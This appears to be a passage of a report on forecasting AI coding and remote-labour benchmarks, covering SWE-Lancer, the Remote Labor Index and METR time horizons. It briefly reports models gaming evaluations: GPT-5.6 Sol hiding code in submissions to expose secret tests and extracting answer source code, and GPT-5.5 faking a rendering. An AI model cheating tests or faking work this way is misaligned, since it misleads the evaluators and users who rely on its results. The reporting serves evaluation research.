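Limits can also affect which scaffold scores higher when their scores are almost equal. In Vats and Golev's experiment, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of tasks in the Goose scaffold, using about 28,000 tokens per solved task, and 50% in OpenCode, using about 1.15 million. The scaffolds count tokens differently, which may explain some of the gap, but a tight token limit would almost certainly have put Goose ahead. Dan and colleagues also found that, for open-weight models, changing the scaffold affects cost more than accuracy.

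### Laboratory claims and independent runs

Question writers also have to decide whose measurement counts. Manifold's 95% market accepts a company's own report, while its SWE-bench Pro market relies on Scale AI's leaderboard. AI Digest's questions resolve to whatever number AI Digest reports, so its organisers have to judge each claim.

The CAIS results give only mixed support for the suspicion that companies inflate their scores. Most of the disagreement over the OpenAI models came from the scaffold. GPT-5.4's reported score was 7.2 points above its Terminus-2 score, and using Codex closed 4.2 points of that gap. For GPT-5.4 nano, Codex closed all but 0.3 points of a 15-point gap. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in CAIS's test than in Anthropic's report.

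Independent runs can also produce inaccurate scores. Many outside testers reach models through commercial services, and Epoch AI names faults in these services as the biggest source of evaluation errors. Some services return empty or cut-off answers, which then count as wrong. The problem is worst for new models, which are the most likely to set a record. A forecasting question that requires an independent run will therefore tend to resolve later than one that accepts company claims, and sometimes on a lower score.

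Independent leaderboards also differ in what they allow. The SWE-bench website has a full leaderboard open to any system, including those that make several attempts and review them, and another that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with only a command line. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in mini-SWE-agent at a medium reasoning setting, compared with the 80.9% used to resolve AI Digest's 2025 question. In October 2025, Manifold's traders had given a 3% chance to the range that includes 74.4%. More reasoning or another model might have raised the score, but a question limited to mini-SWE-agent could easily have had a different answer.

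### The most a system can do and what a user gets

A forecasting question can count either the best result anyone gets from a model or the result an ordinary user would get. Both choices are defensible, and they suit different outcomes.

The best result a model can get suits questions about danger and about when AI will first be able to do something. In Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. It solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the older of two sets. This standard is reasonable for attacks because an attacker can often try again easily and will know when an attempt has worked. It also suits forecasts about AI companies automating their own research, because a company can build a scaffold around its model, pay for many attempts and keep the fastest program.

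A question about the "best obtainable" score has the drawback of setting no limit on attempts or scaffolds. More attempts can raise pass@k but never lower it, and a new scaffold can raise an old model's score. Unless the question sets a budget, the answer depends partly on how much someone was willing to spend.

Forecasts of adoption, productivity or jobs are better based on the performance a user gets. Brand and Denain recommend watching the single-attempt score because it is closest to the experience of using a tool such as Claude Code. By that standard, the scaffold should also be one that people use at work. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models explore, search and run code 1.5 to 2 times as much in their makers' own tools as in a generic scaffold, and score noticeably higher. A minimal scaffold is useful for comparing models but may understate the performance a paying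 customer gets.

A pass rate also leaves out some of what users experience. Goose and OpenHands, the third scaffold in Vats and Golev's study, had almost the same pass rate with Qwen. When Goose failed, it usually stopped without committing to a solution. Several of OpenHands' failures, however, were plausible but wrong solutions that a user would have to catch.

The two standards lead to similar conclusions when correct results are easy to recognise. Otherwise, extra attempts mostly create work for the reviewer. Five patches from the system that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs will probably include one that works, but a maintainer still has to find it.

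## Freelance payouts as a measure of coding ability

SWE-bench gives a ten-minute fix the same weight as a change that takes a day. In February 2025 OpenAI released a benchmark that weights each task by its payout. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,400 programming jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The jobs' real payouts total $1 million, and a system's score is the combined payout for the jobs it gets right.

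### How SWE-Lancer awards the money

Ben's Bites' *SWE-Lancer* gives the number of jobs as 1,488, which makes the average payout about $670. Payouts range from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature.

In the coding tasks, end-to-end tests check the system's code by operating the whole application as a user would, for example by clicking a button and checking what appears. The results don't depend on function names, so these tests should avoid the fault that OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Verified's get_annotation problem. Experienced engineers verified each test three times.

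The management tasks require no coding. The system reads competing proposals for a job and earns the payout if it picks the one the original engineering manager chose. With four proposals, picking at random would earn the payout a quarter of the time. The manager may have had reasons the system cannot see, such as past work with one of the freelancers. A higher total can therefore mean that a system has become better at predicting managers' choices rather than at programming.

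Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most in the first tests, just over $400,000 of the $1 million. On SWE-Lancer Diamond, the part that OpenAI made public, it earned $208,050 of $500,800, or 41.5%, according to The Decoder.

Internet access had been a major cause of variation in SWE-Lancer scores, and in July 2025 OpenAI revised the tasks to run without it. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a separate implementation of the test, has 463 tasks, all from the code of one company, Expensify. A good score is evidence about work on a single application, and other freelance programming may be quite different.

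Few laboratories seem to report SWE-Lancer now. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it would publish the updated results in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models. But LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer* lists only four models, led by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex at 66.3%. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, includes 14 benchmarks but not SWE-Lancer.

### Tasks completed and money earned

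Suppose a benchmark has one $16,000 job and twenty $200 jobs, worth $20,000 in all. A system that does only the small jobs completes 20 of the 21 tasks (95%) but earns only $4,000 (20% of the money). A system that does only the large job completes 5% of the tasks and earns 80% of the money. The share of tasks completed is the better guide to how often a client with a typical job would be satisfied, but the share of money earned is closer to how much of clients' spending the system could replace.

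The money score also depends more on luck. If a system has the same chance of completing each job, the standard-error formula used for SWE-bench also works for its share of tasks. For its share of the money, the formula needs an effective number of jobs, calculated from their prices w:

(Σw)²/Σw²

In the example, with one $16,000 job and twenty $200 jobs, the effective number of jobs is 20,000²/(16,000² + 20 × 200²), or about 1.6. The 21 jobs therefore give about as much information about the money score as one or two equally priced jobs would. For a system with a 50% chance at each job, the standard error is 11 percentage points for the share of tasks completed and 40 for the share of money earned. SWE-Lancer's payouts are much less concentrated, since a $32,000 job is only 3.2% of the total.

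### Judging work that tests cannot check

In October 2025 CAIS and Scale AI extended the idea to other kinds of freelance work with the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added a few projects from elsewhere and kept 240 after screening.

Each project consists of a brief, any files needed, and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. Another asks for a browser game in which players merge falling objects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost $22,500. The researchers keep all but ten of the projects private to prevent contamination.

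A test suite can't measure whether an advertisement is good enough, so three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In the first round, an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. That is close to what chance would produce, because nearly all the AI work in that round failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers' other checks are more convincing. They reviewed every success themselves and found no wrongly rejected work among 50 randomly chosen projects. Reviewing every success was easy when there were only a handful,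 and they expect evaluators to agree less as the AI's work becomes more complex.

Replacing the evaluators with an AI judge has not worked. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes a judge that CAIS had calibrated on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.33%. On one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, and noticing this required opening the 3D model. A forecast question that accepted automated judging could have resolved on a score two or three times too high.

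### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

| Published | System | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
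| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Better test conditions probably account for part of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% in July. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the earlier spending limit as $30 per project. CAIS raised it to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also gave the models more than 30 professional applications and added a second AI agent that criticises the work and sends it back for revision. CAIS did not publish a score for an older model under the new conditions, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from better models.

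The November rise is easier to credit to the model. Anthropic's table puts Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and its successor, Fable 5.2, at 41.3%.

Fable 5's score also changed after publication. ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of 240 projects. CAIS first published a score of 16.1%, or 35 successes out of 218, and noted that it would fall to 14.6% if the model failed the remaining 22. The later score of 15.8% implies that the model succeeded on three of them. A forecast question with a 16% threshold could have resolved Yes at 16.1% and No at 15.8%.

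### How much of the RLI is coding

Coding is a small part of the RLI. The 240 projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio production and architecture. About five of the 23 involve writing code or processing data: web development, game development, web and mobile design, data extraction and data analysis. The researchers left out desktop apps, mobile apps and software testing. They also avoided work such as back-end development, which deals with the parts of an application that users don't see, because evaluators could not easily assess it in a web browser.

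Almost any SWE-bench benchmark is therefore a better choice for forecasting software engineering ability. But coding skill probably affects the RLI score more than the list of categories suggests, because a model can write a program to build a 3D object or animate a video. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can use code to make animations and educational videos with sound.

The 41.3% score does not measure the share of all freelance work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the score too low as an estimate of that share. They also excluded work that requires teamwork or contact with clients, which probably makes it too high. The score does not show that AI can do a regular job either. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch AI's standard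 for its own employees.

### What sets the price of a job

The RLI also reports dollars earned, which can rank systems differently from the number of projects completed. In its first results, Grok 4 completed five projects and earned $858, while GPT-5 completed four and earned $1,180. Manus came first on both measures, with six projects and $1,720. But a system that completed only the $22,500 project would have earned 13 times as much as Manus, and almost 16% of all the money available.

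A job's price depends heavily on how much work it involves. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, compares AI-related jobs with others. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), the AI-related jobs had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts also worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Price and working time are similarly linked in the RLI, where their logarithms have a correlation of 0.785.

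If price mostly reflects hours, weighting by price gives more credit for harder work only if longer jobs are harder for AI. CAIS found that success rates on the RLI stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased. A project's price on the RLI therefore roughly measures how much human work a success could replace, but it is a poor guide to how difficult the project was for the model.

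Some of the prices are also estimates. The RLI's freelancers reported their own figures, and some gave what they considered a fair price for redoing the work. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), a benchmark inspired by SWE-Lancer, uses only estimated prices. It reports a total value of roughly $1.6 million for just over 1,100 tasks, but at its reported average price of about $306, they would be worth only about $340,000.

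### Earnings on a test and earnings in a market

A freelancer has to win a job before earning anything, and then often has to discuss the work with the client and revise it. A system tested on SWE-Lancer or the RLI gets every job without applying. The RLI's briefs are complete, and the researchers told the agents not to ask questions.

Prices would also change if AI could do the work. Suppose a system could do the twenty $200 jobs in the earlier example for $2 each. It would earn $4,000 on the benchmark, but clients with access to the same system would soon stop paying $200. The RLI's measure of this effect is autoflation, the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when clients use the cheapest method that works. In the example, the cost falls from $20,000 to $16,040, or by 19.8%. Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work, so a client's actual savings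 would be smaller.

AI already appears to be changing the market these prices came from. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). More than half of the RLI's projects are in that price range. Huxiu also reports that entry-level jobs on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

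SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 Upwork freelancers between 2021 and early 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. A freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, work history and client ratings became worse ones. Other changes in the economy may have contributed, but if a benchmark keeps its old prices, its dollar total can rise while the market value of the same work falls.

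### What forecasters asked

The Manifold question *Will SotA on SWE-Lancer (Diamond) reach 400K USD (80%) in 2025?* required payouts of at least $400,000 on the Diamond set, nearly double Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $208,050. "SotA" means state of the art, the best result so far. The result had to include both kinds of task, with one attempt per task, and credible reports from laboratories or outside testers were accepted.

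The two figures in the question's title match only if the task set is worth about $500,000. If a revision removed $50,000 worth of tasks, $400,000 would be 89% of the total, making that threshold harder to reach even though the wording stayed the same. GPT-5.1 Codex's 66.3% does not settle the question, because it may be a share of tasks rather than of money. It is unclear how the question resolved.

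Manifold's market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* copies a question from AI Digest's 2026 survey and covers scores published by the end of 2026. In February 2026, when no official score had passed 5%, its 20 traders thought the most likely range was 20–30%, with a 24% chance. They gave an 11% chance to the 40–50% range, which includes Fable 5.2's score, and a 22% chance to anything higher.

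The market resolves on official releases from Scale AI or CAIS, so Anthropic's table does not count. In July, the top score on Scale's leaderboard was Fable 5's 15.8%. If neither organisation publishes a score of 20% or more for a 2026 model, the market will resolve to 10–20%. Eli Lifland, who makes the final decision, may include a 2026 model that is evaluated after the end of the year. If a new version of the RLI with comparable scope appears, the question will move to that version.

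The question's spending rule could also disqualify a score. It sets a wage-based limit like the one in AI Digest's 2025 RE-Bench question and gives a method for calculating it. For a system that completes N% of the projects, the organisers add up the human prices of the cheapest N%, then add the highest price in that group for each project the system fails. The RLI's prices are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of $200 and a mean of $633. The rule would therefore allow about $40 per project for a score of 15.8% and about $110 for a score of 41.3%. CAIS let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project in July, so if the model used more than about a quarter of that on average, a strict reading of the rule would disqualify its score.

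The criteria for Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* rely on Scale's leaderboard alone and include no spending limit. In March 2026, its seven traders gave 2027 a 65% chance, 2028 19% and 2026 9%. They gave 2% to 2025, which was already over, so small differences between the probabilities mean little.

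## How a task-completion time horizon is calculated

A freelance job's price mostly reflects how long the work takes, and METR measures that time directly. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because ordinary benchmarks cannot compare models of very different ability. Old models score near zero on tests that are hard enough for new models, which quickly saturate easier tests.

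### Tasks and human times

The first version had 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR needed these to measure old models, since GPT-3 failed everything that takes a person more than a minute. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing financial trades so that it uses graphics chips and runs 30 times faster. The other seven are the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench.

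To time the HCAST tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the AI systems and earned bonuses for speed, and METR recorded their screens to check for cheating. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half.

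Failed attempts do not count. On HCAST and RE-Bench together, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR's researchers estimated the times of 21 tasks. Every RE-Bench problem counts as an eight-hour task, and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

Task times also depend on who is timed. METR's contractors were new to the code they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with METR's own programmers on problems in METR's internal software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could finish in two hours. By those ratios, someone who maintains the code might need 7 to 24 minutes.

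### From test runs to a horizon

METR puts each model in a scaffold and runs it six times on every task, down from eight in the first paper. Each run either passes or fails. METR also looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

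Some tasks are close variants of one another, and a model that solves one will probably solve the rest. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of nine crossword puzzles, for example, would count as much as three unrelated tasks.

The next step is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the passes and failures. If t is a task's human time and h is the model's 50% horizon, the model's chance of success is

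p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit each model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses logarithms on the assumption that going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two. That assumption fitted the first set of tasks well, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates.

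Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. To find its 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. The formula then requires

0.6 × (log2 h − log2 t) = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386

Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 halvings shorter than four hours. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. The same curve gives these chances at other lengths:

| Human time of the task | Chance of success |
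|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 20 hours | 20% |

The fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical of real results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. In the first paper it was 212 days, or about seven months.

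METR calculates the uncertainty by resampling. It randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and recalculates the horizons and the doubling time. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval, which was 171 to 249 days for the doubling time. The intervals for individual models' horizons were much wider, but their errors tend to go in the same direction. A draw with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon, which moves the trend line up but has little effect on its slope.

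### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

In January 2026 METR published a note by one of the method's developers on common misreadings of time horizons. A four-hour horizon means that the AI can replace about four hours of one person's work half the time, not that it can work alone for four hours. The AI usually finishes much faster than the person would.

A model's success rate varies among tasks of similar length, including those near its 50% time horizon. METR's results page gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

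A manager also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon. According to METR, some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot. On the example curve, the model with a four-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of less than three minutes.

Even that figure would be unreliable, because the curve has only two parameters to fit both easy and hard tasks. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model has not got worse at anything. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible, no model could reach 99% success, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

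A doubled horizon also does not mean twice as much automation, because an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that each take a person longer to fix.

Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. For some work, human time hardly predicts success. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly track engineers' hours, did not correlate with a model's success rate. The note's author writes that he still does not know why. The Remote Labor Index results suggest the same, so the SWE-Lancer result was probably not a fluke.

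Very long horizons are hard even to define. METR's tasks are self-contained, while people usually do months-long projects together. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who does the whole job independently. Results from METR's first suite can't show which, because none of its tasks involves a conversation with a person. Combining short tasks doesn't produce a long one, since METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

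### Three versions of the test

METR (2026) released version 1.1 in January. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. The 15 were removed mostly because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so METR used estimated times for the rest.

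The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The horizon's doubling time for models released since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the time horizon in version 1.1 is a slightly different measure from the earlier one.

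By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the range that this version could measure reliably too. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues reported results from a second suite, with tasks of up to 200 hours, longer than the 167 hours METR counts as a working month. The doubling time on the second suite was 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9).

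| Version and models | Longest tasks | Doubling time in months | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, since 2019 | About 30 hours | 7.0 | 5.6–8.2 | 3.3 times |
| Version 1.1, since 2019 | About 30 hours | 6.5 | Not given | 3.6 times |
| Version 1.1, since 2023 | About 30 hours | 4.3 | 3.5–5.3 | 7 times |
| Version 1.1, since 2024 | About 30 hours | 2.9 | Not given | 17 times |
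| Second suite, November 2026 | 200 hours | 3.6 | 2.1–4.9 | 10 times |

The row for version 1.1 since 2019 uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.

The interval for the second suite excludes the original seven-month doubling time but includes both of version 1.1's more recent figures. The second suite's results thus confirm that growth has been faster than the 2019–2025 average, but they do not show that it sped up again in 2026. Kwa and colleagues had already found a doubling time of about three months when they used only models from 2024, but they thought they had too little data to extrapolate from it.

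Models did worse in the second suite, where feedback is slow or unclear. According to Newsroom America, they failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is a likely reason for the difference, because it works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction.

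The first paper had looked for a similar weakness. Kwa and colleagues gave each of the longer tasks one point for each feature it had from a list of 16 that make real work messy, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Success rates fell by about eight percentage points with each extra point, but models had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. This seemed to give only limited support for extending the trend to real work, because the average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

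### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Applied to AI, the method estimates each system's ability from the tasks it solves, and each task's difficulty from which systems solve it.

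In its simpler form, their model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2 t)

Here α is an AI system's ability and f converts the time a task takes a human into the task's difficulty. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a curve that can bend to follow the data, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

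To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models on about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both models predicted better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures. The estimates changed most for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the methods gave almost the same horizons.

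In the reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, after rescaling, matched METR's horizons almost exactly, much better than their own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how able AI systems are at this kind of task, even where the times it shows are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR's method estimates each horizon without using the model's release date, so the formula does not force the points onto a line.

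They warn that the curve could become flat or steep again beyond the roughly 30 hours that their data cover, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal this. In the second suite, an increase from 20 hours to 200 might therefore be a much larger or smaller step than an increase from 2 hours to 20.

### How wrong the human times could be

METR's calculation treats every human completion time as exact, although many are estimates or come from a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because someone who gives up after three hours shows that the task can take longer than that.

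A systematic error would matter more. If METR's whole group were faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried.

If all the human times are 2.3 times too long, so are all the horizons. On a logarithmic scale, this raises every point by log2 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, and leaves the slope of the line unchanged. The error still moves the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by 1.2 doubling times, which is about five months at version 1.1's rate since 2023.

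An error in estimated task length that grows with the length of the task would change the slope of the trend. METR argues that such an error could not affect the long-run trend much, because its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, it would have added one doubling to the 13, an error of about 8%.

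The same mistake would distort recent growth much more. In version 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 2.4 times, or once every 3.7 months. If the times for the longer tasks were overstated by a factor of two relative to those for the hour-long tasks, the real gain would be 1.4 doublings, or one every 6.4 months. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no human timings.

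The error could also be in the opposite direction. If METR assigned its more skilled people to the harder tasks, its times for long tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened and has asked METR for the data.

### The trend and the single value

The rise remains exponential under all of these checks. Horizons have grown from seconds to many hours since 2019, so errors of a factor of two or three in either direction are small compared with the total change. The doubling time also changes fairly little with how researchers analyse the data. It varies much more with which years they include, from 2.9 to 6.5 months within version 1.1.

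Extending the trend adds uncertainty that better measurement of the past would not remove. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing a single parameter can move the date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last, and there is little data for estimating it.

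A single model's horizon is much less reliable than the trend. When METR changed the software it uses to run its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes. METR attributes most changes in its horizon estimates to new tasks and chance differences between runs, but a forecaster who relies on a single estimate gets the combined effect of all three.

Horizon estimates are least certain when they approach the length of the longest tasks in a suite. For Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.1 gave a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to just over 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a central estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The Opus 4.6 interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months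 of progress at the rate version 1.1 estimates for the period since 2023.

Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, but METR still sees little point in asking whether a new model is slightly below the previous best, 10% above it or 20% above it.

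## Forecast questions that resolve on time horizons

SWE-bench scores cannot exceed 100%, so forecasters eventually run out of higher scores to ask about. They can keep asking about longer time horizons, because there is always a longer task. Hours are also easier to understand, since someone who has never programmed knows roughly what an afternoon's work is, while 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified means little to a person who hasn't seen the problems.

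Horizons are also easier to extrapolate. People forecasting SWE-bench scores had to guess where progress would slow near the ceiling, and many guessed wrong. On METR's chart, they can extend a straight line and read off a date. Nguyen and Fithian mention comparisons with Moore's law (the long-running growth in transistors per chip) and the Keeling Curve (the record of rising carbon dioxide in the air), but caution that a horizon is a statistical estimate rather than a direct physical measurement. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses similar statistics to merge many benchmarks into one score, but the score has no unit an outsider would recognise.

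By spring 2026, forecasters were using the doubling time as a basic input. In April, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and that Lifland had cut his to 4.5.

### The ceiling of the task suite

Time horizons have no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure them do. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 of METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Because only those five tasks provide direct evidence about work of that length, a fault in one of them matters a good deal.

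METR added that result on 8 May 2026, and it was the last point on the version 1.1 chart. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models it had not measured. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not find an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged that the model was roughly on trend, based partly on information that Anthropic shared. That judgment is useful to a forecaster, but it cannot be used to resolve a question about hours.

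METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in its usual scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. A question that resolves to "METR's estimate" therefore can't be resolved until METR settles on one treatment.

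### Four questions and where they stand

AI Digest asked for the doubling time itself in its 2026 survey, and Manifold copied the question. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* is based on a Metaculus question from the blog Astral Codex Ten's yearly forecasting contest. Two more Manifold markets, *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* and *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, resolve on the longest 50% horizon of any model released by the date in the title.

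| Question | Earlier forecast | Relevant result | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time at the end of 2026 | March 2026: 18% under 3 months, 35% for 3–4, 25% for 4–5, 21% for longer | 3.6 months on the November suite | 3.5–4 months |
| Three hours at 80% success in 2026 | April 2026: 86% | 50% horizon of about 40 hours | Yes |
| Best horizon, models released by February 2026 | 57% for 6–8 hours, 13% for 8–16 | About 12 hours | 8–16 hours |
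| Best horizon, models released by August 2026 | December 2025: 69% under 12 hours, 11% for 16–24 | "At least 16 hours" | 16–24 hours, or no answer |

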